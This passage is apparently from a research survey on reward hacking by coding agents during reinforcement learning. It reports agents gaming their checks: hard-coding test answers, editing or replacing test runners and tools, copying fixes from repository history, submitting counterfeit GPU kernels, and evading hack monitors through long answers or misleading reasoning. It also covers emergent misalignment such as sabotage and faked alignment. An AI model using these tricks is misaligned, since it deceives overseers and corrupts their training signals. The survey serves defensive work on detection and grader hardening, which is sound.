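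Less accurate monitors gave less predictable results. With the 90% accurate monitor, the penalty left an average of 15% hacking, because one of the three runs learned to hack. The probe was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet no run learned to hack when the researchers used it for penalties, so overall accuracy evidently isn't all that matters. The 90% monitor's errors were randomly flipped labels, while the probe's errors had some pattern, and the researchers suggest that the probe may have picked up early signs of hacking. When they used the probe for screening, one run did learn to hack.

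The model judge performed worst. It identified hacks with 67% accuracy on a prepared set of answers, but only about 50% on the answers produced during training. It caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks, so its mistakes were mostly false alarms. This was enough for the penalty to keep hacking low, but models learned to hack in two of the three screening runs. With either method, models trained using the judge ended up noticeably worse at programming than those trained with the probe or the ground truth.

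False alarms do more damage when penalising flagged answers than when screening them out, because GRPO gives the whole answer one score. Penalising an honest answer discourages all the sound code in it, whereas screening only loses the answer as training data. At equal monitor accuracy, screening reduced coding performance by about 2.3 points less than penalties did. But hacking exceeded 20% in evaluation in four screening runs and one penalty run. A designer with an imperfect monitor therefore has to give up some coding skill for more protection against hacking.

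Inoculation prompting gave partial protection that varied widely between runs. In some runs the model hacked little once the instruction was removed, while in others it had learned the hack almost completely. The instruction that protected best also reduced coding performance most.

### How hacks got past the monitors

In the failed penalty run, the penalty was too small for a monitor that missed some of the hacks. A correct answer was worth 3, and valid formatting added 0.5. An honest failure therefore usually earned 0.5. A hack that the monitor caught also earned 0.5, because the penalty of 3 cancelled the reward for correctness, and a hack that it missed earned 3.5. With a monitor that caught 90% of hacks, the average hack earned

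0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which is more than an honest failure. On problems the model couldn't solve, it paid to keep trying the hack.

More generally, let c be the reward for a correct answer, k the penalty and r the share of hacks that the monitor catches. The average reward for a hack is c − rk higher than for an honest failure, so hacking stops being worthwhile only when k is greater than c/r. With c = 3 and r = 0.9, the penalty must exceed about 3.33. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but it would also have increased the punishment for honest answers that the monitor wrongly flagged. The same constraint applies to the Qwen team's monitor.

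Screening failed differently in one run with the judge. The model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, much longer than in other runs. The judge was less accurate on long answers and began flagging nearly all of them. This left few attempts in the training update, so the hacks the judge missed made up most of it, and hacking soon became the model's main behavior.

In runs where the model learned to hack, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training. There were too few such runs to establish that the model was learning to evade the monitor, but the longer answers suggest that it was. In a run with the probe, the hacks the probe missed tended to contain more comments, including some that misdescribed the code, which also suggests evasion.

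The researchers could see all this only because the hidden tests identified the hacks that the monitors missed. With only the monitors' verdicts, they would have struggled, as the Qwen team did, to tell honest work from undetected hacking. But the hidden tests cover one loophole that the researchers designed, and a real training environment may have several that nobody knows about.

### Held-out tests, file edits and judges

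*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways of detecting hacks in finished work. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, a file for its solution, some of the tests and the script that ran them. It could edit any of these files. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent.

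In nine of the problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. On these, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded expected answers in 44.4% of cases, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, in 33.3%. On the other 145 problems, the rates were 0.7% and 2.1%. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference fits what OpenAI's audits suggested about tests that no solution based on an honest reading of the task would pass.

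Much more often, Claude Code submitted a heuristic solution, one that works on many inputs without solving the general problem. It did this in 20.7% of the sound problems. For example, a program might search exhaustively when the input is small and return 0 whenever it is large, because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues classify this as undesirable but not as outright hacking, since an honest programmer who is stuck might do the same.

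A program that only recognises the visible tests and returns stored answers will fail on almost any new input, so held-out tests will usually catch it. They are poor at catching a program that combines a mostly general algorithm with special treatment for the visible tests it would otherwise fail. If the algorithm is right on 95% of inputs and the ten held-out tests are typical inputs, the program passes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Even a hundred tests would miss any fault that appears only on a kind of input they don't include.

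Six of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed the visible tests, and three of those also passed the held-out tests. The held-out tests also wrongly flagged a few legitimate solutions, each of which failed a single test because it was too slow or missed an unusual case. Requiring several failures before flagging a solution would have cleared these but let more of the mixed solutions through.

A filter that checks only passing attempts would also miss some hacking. At least two of Claude Code's three hard-coded submissions failed even the visible tests. The agent had covered only some of the cases, and in many of these attempts it had gone back to working on a real solution.

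Detecting edits to the test files was no more reliable. Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script six times, but its solution was correct each time, and the researchers think it had learned to clean up after itself. In one other case it changed the script, which they counted as a hack even though its solution was also correct. Checking the test files for edits also can't detect hard-coded answers, because the agent writes those in its own solution file.

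The best detectors were model judges, which read the problem and the final solution and classified the solution as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On the sound problems, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. But the Codex and Claude submissions contained only 12 confirmed positive cases, and people reviewed mainly the submissions that some detector had flagged. A hack that every detector missed would have counted as legitimate, so the judges' low false negative rates partly reflect how the researchers labeled the submissions.

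They also ran newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, using only GPT-5 to detect hacking. Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable, but there was no significant trend across all models. The set of problems stayed the same, so stronger models may have hacked less because they could solve more of the problems without cheating.

### Programs that pass every visible test

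EvilGenie drew its held-out tests from the same pool as its visible ones, but *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) deliberately makes the two sets different. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a whole system, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the held-out tests combine the same features as real users would, without adding requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping in separate queries, and a held-out test might use both in one query.

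The gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests. Agents got nearly perfect visible scores in almost every case, but the gaps were large. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under three strategies for searching through candidate programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

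The most blatant case came from Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex. Asked to write a C compiler, it stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure dropped it because the lookup table had a higher visible score, so selection alone favoured the hack, without any training of the model.

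Deliberate exploits like this were rare, however. Usually the agent had built each feature separately, and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had created. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That seems too broad, because a gap can also come from what looks more like an ordinary oversight than cheating. A separate compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, had a gap of 14.5 points even though nobody had optimised it on SpecBench. The gap arose mostly because the compiler accepted invalid programs, and the test suite that guided its development contained only valid ones.

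The distinction matters less for training than for judging an agent's character, because the reward reinforces the disconnected database as strongly as a working one. Giving agents visible tests that combined features had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy more tests with competing requirements.

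An auditor can write new tests after seeing what an agent did. In *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model reads each passing attempt, looks for a requirement the attempt may have broken and writes a test for that requirement. The reference solution must pass the test and the agent's attempt must fail it. A second model then checks the test against the task's instructions alone and rejects it if it tests for something that isn't in them.

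An audit of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks by models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found that 34.4% were incorrect. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were handwritten by experts to avoid the usual weaknesses. Most examples are probably oversights, but some look deliberate. In one task, which required a compressed file smaller than the original, the agent cut the end off the file. This left it unreadable, but the attempt passed because the test compared only the lengths.

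Tests that a model wrote without seeing the attempts found far fewer of these faults. On three of the benchmarks, an earlier method of that kind recovered 9.9% of the refutations. Yao and colleagues recovered 72.4% with a version of their own method that audits only a few attempts per task and reuses the resulting tests on the rest. But about half of the attempts that this version refuted had survived the full audit, so using it as a reward might punish a lot of acceptable work.

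### Tests that no honest solution can pass

In the comparisons so far, somebody had to decide which attempts were hacks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the need for that judgment by altering the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the instructions, which makes it impossible to pass honestly. One version changes a single expected answer, so a function that should return 4 must return 5. In another, the tests require both 4 and 5. The instructions are to follow the written description and not to modify the tests, so any pass means that the agent broke the instructions in some way.

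The researchers took the repository tasks from SWE-bench Verified and removed any altered task that the original fix or an unchanged repository could pass. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of single-function problems with one wrong answer. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures describe an older generation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent set of transcripts, containing 103 attempts by Qwen3.5-27B at problems of this type. Of these, 42 end in a successful hack, though this describes the make-up of the collection and isn't a measured cheating rate.

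Agents cheated in four ways. They edited the tests, special-cased the test inputs, redefined when two values count as equal, or made a function return different answers on successive calls. On the contradictory repository tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four methods. Making the tests read-only therefore helped with Claude Opus 4.1 but did not block the other three methods. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

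The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often GPT-5 cheated. On single-function problems with contradictory tests, it cheated 92% of the time when asked to pass all the tests, but 1% of the time when told to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. On the repository tasks, an option to hand the task to a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

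That sensitivity suggests that some of the "cheating" is confusion about which of two conflicting instructions to follow. The LeetCode experiment avoids this problem because an honest correct answer always earns the full reward. ImpossibleBench also can't be used to measure how often agents cheat when a task is solvable. But it provides thousands of attempts known to be illegitimate, which makes it a demanding test for judges.

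Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 the transcripts and asked them to find the cheating. On single-function problems, the judges caught 86% to 89% of it. On repository tasks, Sonnet caught 42% to 50% and Opus caught 57% to 65%. In one case, a judge accepted an agent's claim that it was preserving compatibility with older code, although the change contradicted the task.

The judges did much worse on ImpossibleBench than on EvilGenie. Repository changes spread over many files, and a plausible explanation can make a wrong choice look like a design decision. The EvilGenie cases are also likely to be fairly recognisable, because a detector flagged them and a person confirmed them, while ImpossibleBench counts every pass as a positive case, however subtle. The ImpossibleBench figures are probably the better guide to what a judge would miss in the reward for a bug-fixing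 agent.

### Cheap rules followed by a judge

Running a judge on every training attempt takes a lot of compute, and a judge that raises many false alarms harms the policy. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 4-billion-parameter coding agent from Microsoft Research, used simple rules to decide which attempts a judge should read. The rules look for suspicious text in the trajectory, such as edits to test files or commands that inspect the project's commit history, and they flagged 21.3% of attempts. Three language models then read the flagged attempts, and a majority vote confirmed attempted hacking in 2.5%.

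If the 2.5% is a share of all attempts, as the team's chart of hacking rates suggests, almost nine in ten flags were false alarms. Programmers have good reasons to read old commits and write tests. A reward that penalised every flag would then have wrongly punished nearly a fifth of all attempts. The three judges were fairly consistent, with 93% overall agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.746 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Their agreement is only weak evidence that they were right, as the judges' shared errors on other tasks show.

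The judges see only attempts that trigger a rule, so the rules also limit what the judges can find. Special-casing written into ordinary program files involves no suspicious command, so the judges could easily never see it. To estimate how much the rules miss, a team could send the judges a random sample of unflagged attempts.

Kim and colleagues used this procedure only to analyse attempts afterwards. The reward came from tests, with adjustments for length, and the training environment blocked the hacks directly. For example, if an agent weakened a test, the system restored the original before grading. The team found no successful hacks, and the rate of confirmed attempts stayed at or below 3% while the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.1% to 61.5%. GRPO doesn't reinforce a hack that never increases the reward, which may be why the rate didn't climb as it did in the LeetCode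 experiment.

### What else a model learns when it learns to hack

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to hack its tests in training also began to behave badly in unrelated situations. They gave the model information about reward hacks, through prompts or extra training documents, and then trained it on some of the coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. Once it had learned to hack, the model cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage code, including code for the study itself.

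Preventing the hacking also prevented the wider misbehaviour. One effective way to do this was to penalise attempts that a monitor with access to the ground truth identified as hacks. Ordinary safety training afterwards, using a reward based on human preferences and chat-style prompts, was less successful. The model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so a preference-based reward had to cover a wider range of situations to help. Inoculation prompting also worked; the model still learned to hack, but this no longer led to other misbehaviour. The LeetCode experiment tested whether inoculation prompting stops the hacking itself, which explains its less favourable result.

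In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the effect outside Anthropic. They found consistent hacking across a range of models and training settings. Severe misbehaviour appeared in some evaluations, but not consistently or at high rates in all of them. Hacking therefore does seem to spread to other conduct, but how far depends on the model, the training and the test.

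In these experiments, hacking was also harder to see when training included a KL penalty, a common setting that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. With the penalty, the model learned to hack while its written reasoning described a genuine effort to solve the problem. Without it, the model reasoned openly about the hack and showed more of the wider misbehaviour.

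In March 2025, OpenAI reported that penalising a model for what it wrote in its reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions and go on hacking. Golechha and colleagues found that misleading reasoning can arise even without such a penalty. Meek and colleagues cite evidence that capable models can also learn to disguise their activations, so they use their activation monitor only after training, while the model is working. When the activations move past a threshold in a direction associated with hacking, the system pushes them back. This reduced hacking with little loss of the model's other abilities, and because no reward depends on the monitor, training gives the model no incentive to evade it.

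## Repairing the check and keeping it out of the agent's reach

Many of the hacks in these experiments worked because the agent could change something that the grader later used, such as a test file or the function that ran the tests. Designers can prevent much of this before they add a judge or a monitor. They can grade the work in an environment the agent has never touched, and they can attack the check themselves to find its weaknesses before the agent finds them during training.

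### Grading a patch in a fresh sandbox

*One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a full pipeline for training software-engineering agents at Alibaba. The agent works in one sandbox, an isolated environment with the repository and the software it needs, and grading happens in another.

1. The system resets the repository to its state before the original fix. It deletes later commits and the branches, tags and logs that lead to them, but keeps older tags because some projects derive their version number from them. If this cleaning fails, the attempt is invalid.
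2. The agent works on the issue. It can see the written description and the repository, but not the original fix or the hidden tests.
3. The system exports the agent's source changes as a patch, leaving out unsupported binary files and files that the environment itself generated.
4. It starts a fresh sandbox from the same image, resets the repository and applies only the patch.
5. It adds the hidden tests and runs them. The agent earns the reward if the tests for the requested repair pass and the tests for existing behaviour still pass.

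Suppose the agent replaced the test runner in its own sandbox with a program that always reports success. The fresh sandbox used for grading has the original runner, so the replacement has no effect. Altered packages, shell settings and background processes also stay in the agent's sandbox, and edits to the visible tests don't affect the grade.

The patch itself can still interfere with the tests. The Python test runner pytest automatically loads any settings file named `conftest.py` that it finds. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for training agents, reports that an earlier agent used such a file to bypass the tests. The service now excludes test-configuration files from the patch.

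An agent may also have created a file where a hidden test belongs. The grader in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) adds the tests to the agent's own copy of the repository, so it first restores any file the test patch will change and deletes any new file in the way. If the patch still doesn't apply, the attempt fails. It also fails if the runner finds no tests, because an empty run could otherwise look like a success.

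Tests can be wrong even when the sandbox is clean. Before training, *Sandman* checks that each task's original fix passes the tests and that an empty patch fails them. *SWE-Universe* ran similar checks when it built its tasks, but repeating them under the training job's own settings can catch faults that the new environment introduces. Two tasks from SWE-bench Verified failed this check because the empty patch passed.

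### When the result is a whole machine

Replaying a patch works when the patch contains everything that needs checking. But many command-line tasks ask the agent to install software or configure a service, so the result is the state of the machine. In *Train What You Deploy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on such tasks from TMax-15K, an open collection.

Each task has two checkers. The first runs before the agent starts and confirms that the machine is in the state the task assumes. The agent then works without access to the second checker. After the agent exits, the system copies the second checker into the sandbox, runs it and deletes it. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

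The team tested all 14,601 task environments before training and marked about 1,000 (6.9%) as invalid. Most of these (5.9% of the total) failed their own initial check. The system drops attempts on invalid tasks instead of scoring them zero, because a zero would reflect a broken environment rather than a bad attempt.

Adding the checker after the agent finishes stops the agent from reading or editing it, but the checker still runs on a machine where the agent had full administrator rights. Li and colleagues' claim that adding the checker late removes the dominant route to reward hacking in terminal tasks therefore seems too strong. In a similar task from another collection, an agent had to set up a virtual display with three resolutions, which the program `xrandr` should then report. One agent replaced `xrandr` with a script that printed the three resolutions. A checker added after the agent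 finished would have run the same script. For repository tasks, Li and colleagues avoid this problem by replaying the patch in a second sandbox.

### Answers that survive replay

Zhao and colleagues distinguish tampering with the grader from recovering the original fix, which replay can't prevent.

Cleaning a repository's history removes the nearest copy of the fix that an agent is supposed to write. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that copied the fix for a SWE-bench Pro task from the repository's history. The task's image contained 692 references to versions of the code, and the fix was still reachable. After either a manual or an automated repair, repeating the exploit no longer retrieved the fix, and new attempts passed legitimately.

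Blocking these lookups doesn't necessarily make an agent less successful. The training environment in *SWE-Master* (2026) intercepts attempts to retrieve the original fix with git commands and returns a warning. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 61.4% of its tasks with the restriction and 58.4% without it. Without the restriction, the team identified 28 runs in which the model tried to find the fix this way, and 57.1% of them passed, about the same as the overall rate. The team attributes this to the model not being very good at using the commands to cheat. Jain's audit of Opus 4.8 suggests that stronger models are much better at it.

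Cleaning a repository can't stop an agent from fetching a published answer over the internet, so Zhao and colleagues also scan the trajectory for signs such as downloads of the original patch. They score confirmed cases as zero and include them in the average. If they dropped these cases, an agent could raise its average by cheating on tasks it would otherwise fail. The scan has the same limits as other behaviour monitors.

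Replay also has to run the agent's code, which may interfere with the tests from inside the fresh sandbox. Preventing that requires changing the check itself.

### Attacking a check to repair it

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, first measured how many checks were open to attack. They told three leading models to pass tasks without solving them, and didn't show the models the checks' code. Of 1,968 command-line tasks, 323 (16%) could be passed this way. A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), gives the figure as 409 of 1,860 (22%), although both papers report the same number of successful hacks, 3,632.

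Blocking one hack often leaves others. On the display task, agents also passed by installing empty packages with the right names or by starting a dummy process that looked like the display server. Zhong and colleagues therefore repeat the search after each repair, using three agents:

- The hacker tries to earn the full reward without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts per round and can learn from its earlier failures.
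- The fixer reads the successful hack and changes the check to reject it.
- The solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the system discards the change and tells the fixer what went wrong.

The loop stops when the hacker finds nothing new or the budget runs out. The hacker can read the check's code, unlike the agents the check will later grade. This access is meant to compensate for using a weaker model as the hacker. Fixers working on different tasks share repairs to common grading code.

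The team ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and then attacked the repaired checks with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.2% to 16.7%. When the attacker got hints about published hacks, the share fell only from 50% to 39%. The pass rate of honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In a task about debugging a logistic regression, the fixer added a test that compared gradients with a reference. The test blocked faked results but also rejected honest solutions that had added regularization, a standard technique that changes the gradients.

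On KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks, the loop reduced successful attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76% to 0%, and by Claude Opus 4.7 from 61% to 0%. But the final check also rejected every honest solution. To save computing time, the team had replaced the solver with a single reference solution. That solution didn't use the standard method for submitting GPU code, so the test didn't detect that the fixer had blocked that method. Relaxing two defences restored the honest pass rates to 98% and 92%, while successful attacks stayed at 0%.

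A model can easily write a repair that is too strict. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of coding environments in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the original fix. Some weaknesses can't be repaired within the check. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

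### Whether repairs hold against stronger agents

Zeng and colleagues add a separate grading sandbox for whole-machine tasks. They run the reference solution, record which files it changes, and use that record to list the outputs the grader needs. After an agent finishes, the system copies only the listed outputs into the grading sandbox. The fixer can later shorten or extend the list.

A repair must pass three validation steps. A reviewer checks that it hasn't weakened the test or changed the task. Known honest solutions must still pass, and a new agent must solve the task without seeing the check or the reference solution. In one case, all 11 stored solutions passed, but the new agent's solution needed a file that the repair had removed from the list, so the fixer put it back.

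GPT-5.6 Luna ran the loop on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and three stronger models then attacked the result. The percentages show how many individual attacks succeeded, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Attacker | Information given | Original check | Separate sandbox | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Task only | 43.5 | 19.9 | 7.8 |
| | Published hacks | 88.2 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| | The check's code | 82.4 | 89.9 | 49.3 |
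| Claude Opus 5 | Task only | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| | Published hacks | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| | The check's code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Task only | 23.2 | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| | Published hacks | 23.2 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| | The check's code | 83.3 | 78.4 | 40.2 |

The honest solve rate stayed within about two points of its original value for all three models. Without the validation steps, Opus 5's rate would have been 71.2% instead of 91.2%.

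The repairs held up fairly well against stronger agents only when those agents couldn't see the check. On KernelBench, Opus 5 never succeeded after the repairs when it had only the task or published hacks, but it succeeded in 81.1% of attacks when it could read the check's code. Keeping the code hidden therefore still matters after many rounds of repair.

Moving the check to another sandbox did little against attackers who could read it. In a task from the astronomy package Astropy, for example, the first version copied the agent's whole working folder into the grading sandbox, so the agent could submit its own tests in place of the real ones. The fixer limited the transfer to one source file, but the hacker used that file to disable a function that the tests relied on to compare results. When the fixer wrote a new comparison function, the hacker overwrote that too, and the fixer moved the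 comparisons directly into the tests. After further attacks and repairs, Opus 5 failed in all three attempts against the final version, but it succeeded in all three against a version that the fixer had repaired only once, based on attacks collected in advance.

Across all the collections, Opus 5 originally hacked 295 tasks without seeing the check. After the repairs, 201 of them (68.1%) withstood three more attempts. Those 201 tasks may still be hackable, since an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. A policy in training also gets many more attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, and GRPO can then reinforce it. On the other hand, the researchers told Opus 5 to look for hacks, and a policy in training gets no such instruction. Zeng and colleagues leave training against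 the repaired checks to future work.

### What weak tests do to training

Repairing checks takes time and computing power, so it matters how much harm an unrepaired check does. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang measured this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python exercises in two versions. In one, the reward came from the exercises' original tests, about three per task, and in the other it came from a larger set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, and each version had five training runs of 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the method and margin for the main comparison.

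The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. But on 292 held-out problems, the model trained with the stronger tests was 0.20 points better. The upper confidence bound on the difference was 0.75 points, below the preregistered margin of 1.5. The differences for two other small models were also within the margin. The experiment rules out a large loss from training with the weak tests in these conditions, but it couldn't reliably detect a small one.

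This is surprising, because the reward did favour wrong programs. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one attempt passed the weak tests, every passing attempt failed the stronger tests, so all the positive advantage in those groups went to programs that failed the stronger tests. Some of those programs were correct, because the stronger tests also had faults. Zhang's estimate of the share that were wrong fell from 68.84% to 47.57% as the audit found more of these faults.

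The likely explanation is that there was no trick for the model to learn. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes, and their share of the rewarded attempts didn't grow, even when Zhang extended training to 800 steps. On the task that produced the most false positives, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. In the LeetCode experiment, by contrast, replacing the test function worked on every problem, so the model could learn it from all of them. A weakness in shared grading code can help an agent on every task that uses the code, whereas a missing test case usually helps on only one. That is a good reason to repair the shared code first, although Zhang's results come from small models and short exercises.

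Zhang also found a low-compute way to decide which tests to repair. Before training, the model writes 16 programs for each task, and each program is run on both the weak tests and the stronger ones. A task's leakiness score is the share of programs passing the weak tests that fail the stronger ones. The scores predicted where false positives would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks with a score above zero, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removes about half of the false positives.

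## GPU kernels: correctness, speed and a judge for counterfeit solutions

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI systems. In the tasks described here, an agent receives a numerical routine written in PyTorch, a Python library, and must rewrite it to give the same output in less time. It writes the new kernel in CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming language, or in Triton, a higher-level alternative. The usual benchmark is KernelBench, which Zhong and colleagues attacked and repaired. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations such as matrix multiplication, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete neural networks.

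A program can check a new kernel's correctness and speed by comparing its output with that of the original PyTorch code and timing both. But the agent starts with that code, which is already correct, and the easiest way to match its output is to run it. A weak check may therefore reward a counterfeit kernel, which looks new but calls the original code to do the computation or skips the computation.

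In an invented example, a routine multiplies a matrix of inputs by a fixed matrix of positive weights, then replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. PyTorch takes 10 milliseconds in its normal "eager" mode, which runs one operation at a time, and 9 milliseconds after its optimiser, `torch.compile`, rewrites the code. An agent submits a version that takes 5 milliseconds. This version switches on a faster, slightly less precise mode of matrix multiplication, multiplies with PyTorch's own `@` operator, and passes the result to a Triton kernel that copies it unchanged. The ReLU is missing, but every test input lies between 0 and 1, so no result is negative and the outputs match.

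### Turning speed into a reward

The simplest reward multiplies correctness by speed-up:

reward = correct × (reference time / kernel time)

Here "correct" is 1 if the kernel compiles and its outputs agree with the reference on random inputs, within a small tolerance, and 0 otherwise. A kernel must be correct to receive a reward, and its measured speed determines the size of that reward. The counterfeit passes the correctness check and receives a reward of 10/5 = 2.

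Developers have changed this formula in several ways. In July 2025, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues trained Kevin, a 32-billion-parameter model that revises its CUDA kernels over several turns. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Kevin's reward as a weighted sum of correctness and speed-up. Woo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write Triton and capped the speed-up term at 2, because extreme values can destabilise training.

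Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5 with a reward between 0 and 1. A correct kernel with speed-up s earns 1 / (1 + e^−(s − 0.8)). Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, used four reward levels. A failure earns −1. A correct kernel earns 3 if it takes over 5% less time than both eager and compiled PyTorch, and 2 if it beats only eager PyTorch by that margin. Any other correct kernel earns 1.

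The table compares the rules for a case in which the eager and compiled versions take the same time, so that no kernel earns exactly 2 under the four levels:

| Result | Raw speed-up | Capped at 2 | Squeezed | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Correct, half as fast | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Correct, equally fast | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Correct, 1.2 times as fast | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 3 |
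| Correct, twice as fast | 2 | 2 | 0.77 | 3 |
| "Correct", 374 times as fast | 374 | 2 | 1.00 | 3 |

Dai and colleagues rejected raw speed-up as the reward because outliers distort it and it favours operations that are easy to accelerate. Suppose four attempts at one task have rewards of 374, 1.2, 1 and 0. GRPO gives the outlier an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.57, −0.58 and −0.58, so training discourages the genuine 20% improvement almost as strongly as the wrong answer. With the four reward levels, the rewards are 3, 3, 1 and −1, and the advantages are +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51.

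A drawback of the levels is that a kernel that is five times as fast earns no more than one that is 10% faster. CUDA Agent still found large improvements. Its kernels beat compiled PyTorch on 96.8% of KernelBench tasks and were on average 2.11 times as fast, whereas the model it started from beat compiled PyTorch on 27.2%. Much else changed in training, so the levels may not explain this gain, but Dai and colleagues also compared the two rewards directly and report that the levels did significantly better than raw speed-up.

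The GPT-5 project improved correctness more than speed. When GPT-5 had one attempt per task, training raised its share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the share that beat PyTorch's compiler rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. Tehrani and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward. As the table shows, a correct kernel that runs at half the baseline's speed gets more than half the reward of one that runs at twice the baseline's speed.

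Woo and colleagues split the reward within each attempt. The tokens in which the model plans its kernel are rewarded for speed, and the code tokens are rewarded for correctness, so code that faithfully implements a mediocre plan doesn't lose credit for being slow. With ten tries per task, the model trained this way solved 78% of the single-operation tasks. Models trained with the same mix of speed and correctness rewards on every token solved 65% to 75%.

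The gain seems to come more from changing the plans slowly than from separating the rewards. In the split version, planning tokens also counted for only a tenth as much in the update. When they counted in full, the split version solved 71% of tasks. When planning and code both got the speed reward but planning still counted for a tenth, the model again solved 78%. However, a difference of a few tasks out of 100 could easily be chance.

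### How a kernel can be counterfeit

All these rules reward an attempt that calls the reference implementation. Such an attempt is correct and about as fast as the reference, so it earns about 1 under the raw formula, while a real attempt at a new kernel earns 0 if it has a bug. On a task the model can't solve, GRPO would therefore reinforce calling the reference. According to Woo and colleagues, Kevin's developers found this kind of cheating especially common in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

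An agent can hide the call behind a custom kernel that does nothing useful. Tehrani and colleagues found kernels that copied the output, added zeros to it or multiplied it by ones. In other cases the agent defined a kernel and never ran it, or ran it and ignored the result.

Falling back to the reference is harder to judge, because careful programmers also write code that uses a standard routine if a faster one fails. An agent can exploit this by submitting a kernel that never works. In one of Tehrani and colleagues' examples, the program used PyTorch whenever its custom extension was missing. The extension was always missing, so the optimised branch never ran, although it looked genuine.

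Other exploits target the timer. The program that launches a GPU kernel can continue before the kernel finishes. If the timer stops at that point, it measures only the launch. A GPU can also have several work queues, called streams, and a timer that waits only for the main stream misses work in the others.

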